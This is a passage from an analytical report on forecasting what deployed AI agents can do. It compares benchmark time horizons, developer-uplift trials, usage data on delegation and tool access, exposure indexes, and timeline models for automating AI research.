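For a horizon of 27 hours, this gives:

| Required success rate | Longest task, b = 0.4 | Longest task, b = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 2.4 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 95% | 10 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 98% | 2 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 34 seconds | 5.5 minutes |

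A model with a horizon of more than three working days may therefore be reliable enough to make an unchecked payment only if the job would take a newcomer no more than a few minutes. The lower rows of the table are extrapolations. A METR author warns that if even 2% of a benchmark's tasks were faulty, a perfect model would score 98% and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

People also fail, so an agent shouldn't be held to a 100% success rate. Epoch AI notes that the people METR timed succeeded on nearly all four-second tasks but only about half of the hour-long ones. But many of their failures came from giving up early or lacking the right expertise, which would be less common among employees doing their usual work. A firm would do better to compare the agent's error rate with its own bookkeeper's.

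The table may also be too pessimistic about repetitive work. Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data that models usually succeed every time or fail every time on a given test task. If a firm's invoices fall into a few standard types, it can try the agent on each type and hand over those it consistently gets right. A 70% average could then include many invoices that the agent almost always handles correctly. This would not help with unusual jobs, where the firm has no earlier attempts to learn from.

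### A trial with software developers

METR also ran a trial from February to June 2025 to measure whether AI saves time on real work. Experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

A slowdown could happen even though the best horizon at the time was between one and two hours. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a capable newcomer, and maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast on METR's own code. A one-hour task might therefore take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes. Writing instructions, waiting for the agent and checking its work could easily take longer than that.

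The result may no longer hold. In February, METR (2026) published an update from a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and over 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more). They took 4% less time for the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include no effect.

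METR thinks the real time savings were probably larger, because developers withheld the work that AI helped with most. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. If AI saves 50% of the time on a fifth of a developer's work and 5% on the rest, the average saving is 14%, but the trial will measure only 5% if the developer withholds the first group. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

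The trial measures how fast a person works with AI, which differs from D. An agent could complete most of a maintainer's tasks and still save no time if the maintainer had to check every line. The trial is good evidence that benchmark results overstated the practical value of AI to expert developers in early 2025, but it cannot show how much they overstate it now.

### A realistic measure that rose quickly

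Low scores on realistic work can also rise quickly. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often evaluators consider the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

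The success rate rose faster than the time-horizon trend would suggest. At the recent rate, the time horizon doubles about three and a half times in thirteen months. With a slope between 0.4 and 0.56, that should have raised a 2.5% success rate to between 9% and 15%. Even the two other models, at 21%, are above that range. A forecast based on the 2.5% that agents were years from doing freelance work would have been badly wrong.

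The comparison is imperfect because METR's slope comes from software and may not suit freelance projects, and because developers may have focused on the kinds of project in the index once it became well known. Fable 5.2 also fell short on more than half of the projects. The index gives agents their projects directly, so it does not measure whether a client would have given an agent access to its files or accepted its work. Still, the comparison shows that competence on realistic tasks can grow faster than a standard benchmark trend implies, at least for a year.

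### What usage data show about access and delegation

The most detailed public evidence on how people use agents is Anthropic's study from February 2026. It covers Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish, and 998,481 individual tool calls that customers' agents made through its API. The API data include many kinds of agents, but Anthropic cannot join the calls into whole tasks.

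A turn in Claude Code starts when Claude begins work and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes by January 2026.

The extreme percentiles of turn length fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. New users may explain the fall. If 0.2% of experienced users' turns exceed 45 minutes, and newcomers add an equal number of turns that are all shorter, the overall share falls to 0.1% even though nobody has changed how they work. The extreme percentiles therefore reflect the most ambitious users more than people in general.

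Some of Claude's stops suggest missing access, since 12% were requests for credentials or access. Claude stopped more often to have the user choose between approaches (35%), to get test results or diagnostic information (21%), or to clarify a vague request (13%).

The 12% cannot be converted into a value for *a* because it is a share of stops, and one task may include several stops or none. It also omits tasks that people never tried because they knew the agent lacked access. An agent that has to use a bank, a supplier's website and a ledger would probably lack credentials more often than Claude Code, which usually works on files on the user's own computer.

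People are still closely involved in most of what agents do. In the API data, 73% of tool calls seemed to have a human in the loop, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Agents may seldom need to take such actions, or their owners may not let them.

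Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's manual check found that they sometimes included human involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper bound on the involvement visible in the data, although customers may review work later in ways that Anthropic cannot see. Long jobs with many tool calls count for more in this figure than short ones. An agent with a human in the loop might also have succeeded alone, so the figure does not distinguish low competence from low delegation.

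Anthropic found that humans were involved in 67% of tool calls for the most complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds, and experienced users may bring more of the complex jobs.

### Evidence for a deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Delegation and success rose together, but a better model would produce the same pattern without any overhang.

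Users' habits are more persuasive evidence. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. If users become more willing to delegate with practice, newer users are probably holding back tasks that the model could already do. Some of the difference may arise because people who distrust the product are less likely to reach 750 sessions. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, and new users may take time to change the setting.

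More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. A forecaster who treats every interruption as a sign of low delegation would therefore wrongly conclude that users delegate less as they gain experience.

The 42-minute turns measure how long Claude runs, while METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 measures how long tasks take a person, so the gap between them does not measure the overhang. If a new version ran 2.5 times as fast, as one of Anthropic's fast modes does, a 45-minute turn would shrink to 18 minutes even if people delegated the same work. Running several agents in parallel would also shorten the turn.

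The success rates also differ. METR's five hours is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, but the turn lengths include failures. One job may also take many turns, because a turn ends whenever Claude asks a question, whereas METR's agents have nobody to ask. To measure the overhang, Anthropic would need to estimate how long each whole delegated job would take a person, and compare those jobs with similar ones that users chose not to delegate.

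Outside Anthropic's products, many developers deliberately limit their agents. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and found that 68% limited their agents to about ten steps before a person had to intervene. Settling an invoice can easily take more than ten steps, because the agent has to search the mailbox, open the attachment, look up the order and check the supplier's bank details.

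A limit of this kind may be a sensible response to unreliable models. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, completes ten steps without a mistake only 60% of the time. The limit then reflects low competence, and developers may raise it as models improve. If they keep a ten-step limit once each step is 99.9% reliable, it stops the agent from doing work it could do. The survey predates the models of 2026, so the share with such tight limits may well have fallen.

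Use is also uneven across the economy. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API data, and no other field had more than a few per cent. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) uses survey data to build indexes of AI use by occupation and task, and describes adoption at work as "widespread but shallow". Low delegation could explain this, but so could low access or models that are poor at the work. Epoch AI cites a 2025 survey by Lockey and colleagues in which 27% of respondents had never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said AI tools were not helpful, required or used in their work, while only 12% said they did not trust them.

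### Whether the gap is a constant delay

Defenders of benchmark trends often reply that a gap in level does not matter much if growth is the same. Suppose horizons on real work are always k times shorter than on a benchmark. If the benchmark horizon doubles every d months, real work reaches each level later by

delay = d × log₂(k)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the gaps above become delays of one to three years:

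| Comparison | Gap in horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks and METR's 27 hours | about 11 times | 12 months |
| Naam's same-model comparison for OpenAI | 33 times | 18 months |
| Visual computer use and software in 2025 | 40 to 100 times | 19 to 24 months |
| 98% success instead of 50% | 124 to 849 times | 25 to 35 months |

These delays overlap in ways that nobody has measured, so a forecaster should not simply add them together.

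Several findings support a constant delay. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates on messier and cleaner tasks improved at similar rates. METR compared domains and found that visual computer use was about two years behind software but growing at a similar rate. It found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. The rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index suggests that the gap may even shrink for some kinds of work. In a reanalysis, ErnestScribbler also found the doubling time much more stable than the horizons themselves, but tested only the effect of errors in METR's human completion times, not the difference between test tasks and real work.

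Almost all of METR's evidence comes from benchmarks, and METR says it does not know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks is a constant factor or a difference in growth rates. Self-driving was the only domain for which it used data that didn't come from benchmarks, and that domain improved the most slowly.

Witkin argues that METR's measured doubling time may be too short. If METR's contractors lacked the right expertise, they may have taken far too long on long tasks but only slightly too long on short ones, which would exaggerate the growth rate. The argument is plausible, but Witkin has no expert timings across the full range of task lengths to show how large the effect is.

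A constant factor in task length may also not correspond to a constant difference in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for models. If real work has a similar range where difficulty barely rises with length, a company with a 12-minute horizon could move through that range quickly and close part of the gap, then slow down again at longer tasks.

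The most direct evidence against a constant delay is the slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's in-house 80% horizon between June and October 2026. But OpenAI reported in September that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If tasks of a given length became harder over those months, the measured horizon would have grown more slowly than the agents improved. Naam's comparison cannot distinguish between a change in the delay and a change in task difficulty.

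The reply also covers only competence. A better model does not shorten the wait for a bank to allow automated logins, and a firm may never permit unchecked payments above a certain amount. Delegation does seem to be rising in software. According to Anthropic's later study of Claude Code, users now average 20 hours a week with the tool, and the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. There is no comparable data series for finance or healthcare.

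A forecast depends heavily on whether the delay is constant or growing. Suppose agents now have a horizon of 2.4 hours on real research tasks. If that horizon doubles every 3.6 months, like the benchmark horizon, it will reach a working month of 167 hours around September 2028, a year after the benchmark does. If it doubles every seven months, it will not reach that length until mid-2030, and the ratio of the benchmark horizon to the real-task horizon will roughly triple each year until then.

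## Existing forecasts that include tools or adoption

No published forecast appears to project tool access as a separate trend. Researchers who study which jobs AI could affect have compared models with and without added software, but usually at a single date. Forecasters who predict dates extrapolate model competence and account for the difference between tests and real work with an assumption, such as an added delay.

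### Exposure measures

An exposure measure estimates how much of people's work AI could affect. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, considered 19,265 tasks from the O*NET database. Human raters and an early version of GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs, without lowering quality. They used three groups:

- **E0:** neither the model nor added software would save that much time.
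- **E1:** a model with only a chat window would.
- **E2:** the model alone would not, but software that somebody could build on top of it would.

Settling an invoice would probably belong in E2, since a chat window cannot reach the ledger or the bank. Eloundou and colleagues then added up the shares of tasks in three ways:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

| Rater | Model alone (α) | Half weight for added software (β) | All added software (ζ) |
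|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15% | 31% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | 14% | 35% | 56% |

Adding software triples or quadruples the share of exposed tasks with no change in the model. But the software in E2 is hypothetical, and a task counts as exposed if the model or software would let a person do it faster, even if no agent could finish it. ζ therefore doesn't estimate what deployed agents can do.

The half weight in β allows for the extra investment that the software needs. It isn't an estimate of how much of the software exists. If workers had the necessary software for a share s of the E2 tasks, exposure would be E1 + s × E2. With the human ratings, exposure would rise from 18% at s = 10% to 44% at s = 90%. β keeps s at 50%, and Eloundou and colleagues don't predict when anyone will build or adopt the software.

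The averages are also more reliable than the ratings of individual tasks. People and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of the ratings behind α, but two raters who each picked about 15% of tasks at random would agree on about 75%. The correlation between human and GPT-4 ratings was only 0.22 for α, though it was 0.65 for ζ.

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) catalogues over 13,000 existing AI tools and matches them to more than 32,000 skills in 923 occupations. It counts a skill as automatable if there are tools that a language model can use for the relevant tasks. It weights each skill by importance, automatability and prevalence, then calculates what share of wages pays for skills that AI could perform.

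The result is 11.7% of US wages, compared with 2.2% for visible AI adoption. Chopra and colleagues put the larger share at $1.2 trillion, although 11.7% of their $9.4 trillion total is $1.1 trillion. The ratio of the two percentages does not measure access, because visible adoption is concentrated in computing and technology, while the 11.7% also covers administration, finance and professional services.

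The index in effect counts agents as having access to any suitable tool that exists. In the earlier example of an accounts department, tools existed for 80 of 100 tasks, but the agent had access to them for only 18. Chopra and colleagues call their figure a maximum and leave the speed of adoption to later simulations.

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced "observed exposure", a measure that adds data on actual use to Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. It counts a task as covered if the ratings suggest that a model could speed it up and if people use Claude for it often enough at work. Fully automated use gets full weight, while use that assists a person gets half. Anthropic then averages the results across each occupation's tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

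In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical measure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. Observed exposure is hard to interpret because use that assists people gets half weight. The covered tasks would take up 33% of working time if all the use were automated, but 66% if it all assisted people. The gap between possible and actual use could therefore be much smaller than it looks.

Anthropic suggests several reasons for the gap, including model limitations, legal constraints, and the need for specific software or human checks. For example, the ratings treat authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic has not observed Claude doing it. A clinic may not have connected Claude to the necessary software, the law may require a pharmacist or doctor to decide, or the staff may prefer another company's model. Observed exposure combines competence, access and delegation, so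 it is closer to delegated output than to access.

The theoretical exposure ratings are also out of date because they reflect models from early 2023. If Anthropic updates its usage data but keeps the old ratings, observed exposure will approach a limit that no longer matches what models can do.

### Benchmark forecasts at two levels of elicitation

Elicitation is the effort that goes into getting the best results from a model, for example by improving its prompts, tools and scaffold. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. They began with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. A straight line through the best models' ratings gives the expected rating at a future date t, and an S-shaped curve converts the rating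 into a benchmark score:

rating = c·t + k

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m·rating + n)))

They estimated the four constants (c, k, m and n) from past results. In a test on 38 earlier models, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for the best models, compared with 12.5 points for predicting scores directly from dates. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the comparison is only weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

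Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor to measure performance with low elicitation. They added the best published results for high elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their scaffold but 62.2% in the best public one.

In the forecasts, agents reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026 with high elicitation and in January 2028 with low elicitation, a difference of 22 months. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the difference is only six months. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because people had put much less work into scaffolds for Cybench.

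The two curves are scenarios, and the method cannot predict how quickly a typical user moves from one to the other. The high curve also combines the effects of better models and better scaffolds, because the scaffold changes from one data point to the next. In both scenarios the agent has the access it needs to attempt the tasks, so the gap between the curves mostly reflects differences in competence. High elicitation would not help an agent make payments for a firm that refuses to connect its payment system.

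### Forecasts of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. For one method in the scenario's *Timelines Forecast*, the group estimated when agents would reach the top of RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning research tasks, and then added an estimate of how long it would take to get from those agents to ones that could handle real-world tasks.

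The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) instead extrapolates METR's time horizon. The forecaster guesses the horizon needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The model adjusts the trend for changes in computing power and human labour, and for AI speeding up its own development. Repeating the calculation with many parameter values gives a range of dates.

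Any allowance for access has to be included in the guessed horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, originally thought that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but in early 2026 he reduced this to one year. Access is less of a problem for this milestone than it would be elsewhere, because an AI company can connect agents to its own code and computers without asking anyone else. The same date would therefore be a poor forecast of when agents could do a bank's programming.

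The result depends heavily on the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets whether each doubling of the horizon is harder or easier than the one before. An author writing for METR notes that changing this parameter alone can move the predicted date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to estimate it.

Small changes in how long each doubling takes can shift a forecast by years. Suppose a model needs ten more doublings and the next one takes 3.6 months. If every doubling takes equally long, all ten take three years. If each takes 10% less time than the last, they take just under two years, and if each takes 10% more, they take nearly five. With the 10% reduction, even an infinite number of doublings would fit into three years. This uncertainty comes entirely from the trend in competence and doesn't include any uncertainty about what agents can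 access.

The same author avoided time horizons in a simpler model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The share of AI research tasks that AI can automate, f, is

f = 1 / (1 + exp(−v · ln(E/E₅₀)))

E is effective compute, or computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. E₅₀ is the value of E at which AI can automate half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly better models lead to more automation. In a second equation, algorithms improve faster as AI takes over more of the research.

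The inputs are mostly educated guesses. METR assumes that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, that algorithms were becoming five times as efficient each year, and that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Effective compute would then grow 13-fold a year. The range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2.

A rough version of the calculation assumes constant growth and no feedback from automation, and starts with f at 37.5%. With 1/v in the middle of its range, f reaches 99% in late 2031. With the lowest value of 1/v, f reaches 99% at the start of 2029, and with the highest, in mid-2034. The full model's median is in 2032.

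Because f depends only on effective compute, with no separate variable for access, it would keep rising with compute even if every company froze its agents' permissions. METR suggests estimating v from repeated studies of how much AI speeds up work, or from lists of what gets automated each year. Such data would include the effects of wider access, and so would the estimate of v. The forecast would then assume that access keeps widening in step with compute.

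In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways of setting the Automated Coder date, using the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. A simplified version assumes that the gain from AI (uplift minus one) grows exponentially:

uplift after t months = 1 + (U₀ − 1) · 2^(t/d)

U₀ is the current uplift and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for U₀, five months for d and 20 for the required uplift, which put the milestone about 21 months away. U₀ is hard to establish. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. The forecasters took an upper figure of 1.2 from METR's trial, which would lengthen the wait to 33 months. The survey probably overstates uplift and the trial probably understates it, and METR now considers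 its trial method unreliable.

Uplift is measured on real work, so it reflects what agents can access and how much people delegate to them, as well as how competent the agents are. This makes it a better guide to deployed agents than a benchmark, but a single uplift figure cannot show which of these factors is growing. If a company's programmers work faster this spring because it has just let agents run experiments on its servers, a forecaster who extrapolates the improvement mistakes a one-time change for lasting growth.

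Revenue has a similar problem because it also depends on prices and the computing power available to serve customers. The forecasters found that it had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, but their agreement only weakly supports the forecast. The same people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

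### Economic models

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy. One part converts investment into effective compute. Another uses the compute available for training and running AI to calculate which tasks AI can automate and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. The last part calculates economic output, some of which pays for more AI. The model solves for the investment path that gives people the most consumption over time, after discounting the future.

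Automation can lag behind what AI could do because chips, data centres and other capital take time to build. *GATE* represents this delay with adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion expensive. Users of the model can also add uncertainty about how much compute automation requires, which may make investors more cautious.

The delays in *GATE* affect the supply of AI rather than a particular agent's access to tools. Suppose a bank has all the computing power it needs, but its security team takes a year to approve a connection to the payment system. *GATE* has no direct counterpart to this approval, because compute determines which tasks AI can automate in the model. A forecaster could imitate the delay by raising the cost of investment, but that would also slow the construction of data centres, which doesn't depend on the bank's approval.

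### How the models treat access

The table compares the treatment of access in each model.

| Work | Output | Where access enters | Type of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | Share of tasks AI could speed up | None, half or all of the added software | Scenario |
| Chopra and colleagues | Share of wages for skills AI could perform | Complete once a tool exists | Constant |
| Anthropic, observed exposure | Share of work with actual use of Claude | Mixed with competence and delegation | Measured level, no trend yet |
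| Pimpale and colleagues | Benchmark scores | Simple or best public scaffold | Scenario |
| AI 2027, benchmark method | Date of a superhuman coder | Implicit in an added delay | Constant |
| AI Futures Project, time-horizon method | Date of an Automated Coder | Implicit in the required horizon | Constant |
| AI Futures Project, uplift method | Date of an Automated Coder | Implicit in programmers' speed | Trend, mixed with competence and delegation |
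| METR, simpler model | Share of AI research automated | Implicit in the link between compute and automation | Constant |
| *GATE* | Automation and economic output | No separate term | Absent |

The uplift method comes closest to measuring a trend, but it covers programmers at AI companies, who probably have unusually good access. The exposure measures cover far more occupations but don't track change over time. Combining the two would not produce a trend for those other occupations, because growth in coding uplift does not show how quickly hospitals or accountants are connecting their systems to AI agents.

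### How forecasts for 2025 fared

Most forecasts for 2025 concerned benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI and expected rapid progress. Its end-of-year results also provide a check on the January 2026 forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues. The table gives their high-elicitation forecasts, except for RE-Bench, for which they made only a low-elicitation forecast.

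| Measure | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (human expert = 1) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | none | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | none | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Both sets of forecasts were somewhat too high for SWE-bench Verified and much too low for Cybench. Measured in log-odds, Cybench scores rose nearly twice as much as the survey's median forecast implied. Epoch AI thinks that some respondents did not extrapolate the existing trend, and that others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skills.

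The large error by Pimpale and colleagues on RE-Bench has a likely explanation in their own paper. They warned that their data came mostly from before reasoning models, which use more computing power while answering, and that METR had put little effort into elicitation on RE-Bench. They expected agents to match the human experts around December 2026, a year late, although their 95% interval began in August 2025. (The result of 1.13 covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks.)

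These forecasts misjudged agents' competence, including how well scaffolds bring it out. The benchmarks supply the tools their tasks need, so slow approvals or missing logins cannot explain the errors.

The revenue error is different because revenue depends on what customers do with AI. Part of the error came from the $4.7 billion baseline that the survey gave respondents, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still too low by a factor of 1.6.

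The same people were roughly right about most benchmarks, so an unexpected jump in competence probably doesn't explain all of the remaining error. Access may have widened faster than they expected. Customers connecting agents to 60% more tasks could account for the remaining factor, but so could 60% more customers with the same access. Nobody in the survey forecast access or delegation separately, so we can't tell from the data which one they got wrong.

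### Forecasts made or revised in 2026

The clearest error in forecasts from early 2026 was to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It forecast, as a best guess, that growth would slow during 2026 and return to a doubling time of seven months in 2027, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year. The forecast for 2027 could turn out to be right.

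Cotra also expected less growth at first. In January, Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a range of 15 to 40 hours (the 20th to the 80th percentile). In March, Cotra raised the estimate to over 100 hours for software tasks like those in METR's test. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had at least once solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, though it solved only four reliably.

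In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is much closer to Cotra's original forecast, but they used new, harder tasks. If the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was right and the horizon then doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 95 hours on the old tasks by the end of the year, close to Cotra's revised figure. The old tasks are too short to check this, so we would have to decide which tasks count before scoring Cotra's forecasts. Whichever tasks we choose, the disagreement is about competence and how to measure it.

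Another error concerned differences between kinds of software work. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research admits to having expected time horizons to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, but the actual ratio seemed to be around 20. This fivefold error equals 2.3 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the recent rate. The forecaster had estimated the general trend but underestimated how much agents benefit from being able to test their own work.

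Longer-range forecasts have moved in both directions. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier model of AI automation, originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, updating the model's inputs for faster growth in compute and better algorithms brings that date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Between April and December 2025, the group's own median forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mainly because the forecasters changed how they modelled AI's contribution to research and less because of new evidence.

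The forecast timelines shortened again within months. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had lowered the estimated doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months and the required horizon from three years to one.

A simple exponential calculation suggests that most of the revision came from the measured trend in competence. An 80% horizon of one hour must double about 12.5 times to reach three working years. The shorter doubling time cuts the wait from 69 months to 50, and the lower requirement cuts it further to 44. The forecasters also mention the rapid adoption of coding agents, with Claude Code reaching $2.5 billion in annualised revenue, but at that point their calculation did not include adoption as a separate factor.

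By mid-2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. Progress looked slower on one measure, the overall speedup that AI gives to AI software research. This was partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of what that speedup was when the scenario began, having overestimated the real-world effect of the models available then. We can't tell from the speedup alone whether those models were less competent, had less access or were given less of the work than the forecasters had thought.

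## Estimating the model and the data it would need

A forecaster who knew *a* and *p* for every task could calculate deployed capability by multiplying and adding. In practice, forecasters have proxies, such as the time horizon and the number of systems a firm has connected, and must estimate how much deployed capability rises when each proxy doubles. If competence and access rose together in the past, forecasters cannot estimate these effects separately from past records of deployed capability.

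### Why one time series is not enough

Suppose the share of tasks that a firm's agent could complete rose steadily from 10% to 20% in a year. Over the same year the model's time horizon doubled every four months, and so did the number of systems the firm had connected, from 2 to 16 (all the figures are invented). A simple equation for this is

D = D₀ · 2^(v·x + w·s)

where D₀ is the starting value, x is the number of times the horizon has doubled, s is the number of times the connections have doubled, and v and w are the weights on competence and access. By the end of the year x and s were both 3 and D had doubled once, so v + w must be one third. Nothing in the data determines how to divide that third between them.

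In the second year the horizon keeps doubling, but the firm has no more systems to connect, so s stays at 3.

| Weight on competence (v) | Weight on access (w) | Month 4 | Month 8 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 12.6% | 15.9% | 20% | 40% |
| 1/6 | 1/6 | 12.6% | 15.9% | 20% | 28% |
| 0 | 1/3 | 12.6% | 15.9% | 20% | 20% |

All three versions fit the first year perfectly, but their forecasts for the end of the second year differ by a factor of two. Daily data would not help distinguish the versions, because the two curves would still rise together.

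Real trends never match this closely, so a regression will always produce some answer. But if the correlation between the two series is 0.99, the standard errors on the weights are about seven times as large as they would be for uncorrelated series. The small differences between the curves may also be mostly measurement error, because individual time horizons are so uncertain.

Researchers who study AI training have the same problem separating the effects of more computing power from those of better algorithms. In one check on their main results, Ho and colleagues regressed models' capability scores on training compute and release date. They estimated that algorithms became about 20 times as efficient each year, with an interval from 7 to 40. They note that better algorithms probably went along with more compute, which makes it hard to tell which contributed more.

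Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that developers' choices cause a further error. A developer decides how much data to train on after seeing how good its algorithms are. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, a regression wrongly attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data. In Whitfill's simulation, algorithms improved by 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between the amount of data and the unobserved quality of the algorithms was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much Whitfill assumed algorithms vary.

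Firms also choose which systems to connect. A firm with tidy records and skilled staff may connect more systems and get more out of each one, so comparing it with other firms would overstate the effect of access. If firms instead connect more systems to make up for weak staff, the comparison would understate it.

A forecaster could not safely attribute to access all the growth that benchmarks don't explain and then extrapolate it, because for deployed agents that remainder would also include the effects of better scaffolds, more skilled users and any error in the benchmark. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the usual estimate of algorithmic progress as a similar remainder, the increase in capability left over after accounting for training compute.

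### Rerunning old and new models

The most direct way to separate the trends is to run an old and a new model with both old and new tools, on the same tasks. Most grid experiments so far have compared models and tools from about the same date. A grid for forecasting would compare two dates, say a year apart:

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% |
| New model | 35% | 60% |

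In this invented example, success triples over the year. If the forecaster changes the model first and then the tools, the model accounts for 51% of the growth on a log scale. If the tools change first, the model accounts for 63%. Neither order is more correct, so it is best to report both percentages, or their average of 57% with the range.

All four cells are necessary because the separate gains may not predict the combined one. The new tools alone multiply success by 1.5 and the new model alone by 1.75. Multiplying these gains predicts 52.5% success for the two together instead of 60%. This method can also overestimate the combined gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reran old and new ways of training small language models, changing one component at a time. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern method would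 need 21.7 times less compute than the old one, but it needed only 7.9 times less.

The size of a gain also depends on the level of performance at which it is measured. When Gundlach and colleagues required better performance from both kinds of model, the advantage of the modern design rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold. A rerun of agents should therefore use tasks at several levels of difficulty and more than one pair of models.

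The data should also record which tasks each agent completed, not just how many. If new tools let an agent do 15 more tasks but make it fail at 5 it could do before, the total would show only a gain of 10. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) made this kind of task-by-task comparison for agents that work with images, and found that tools did not consistently enlarge the set of problems they solved.

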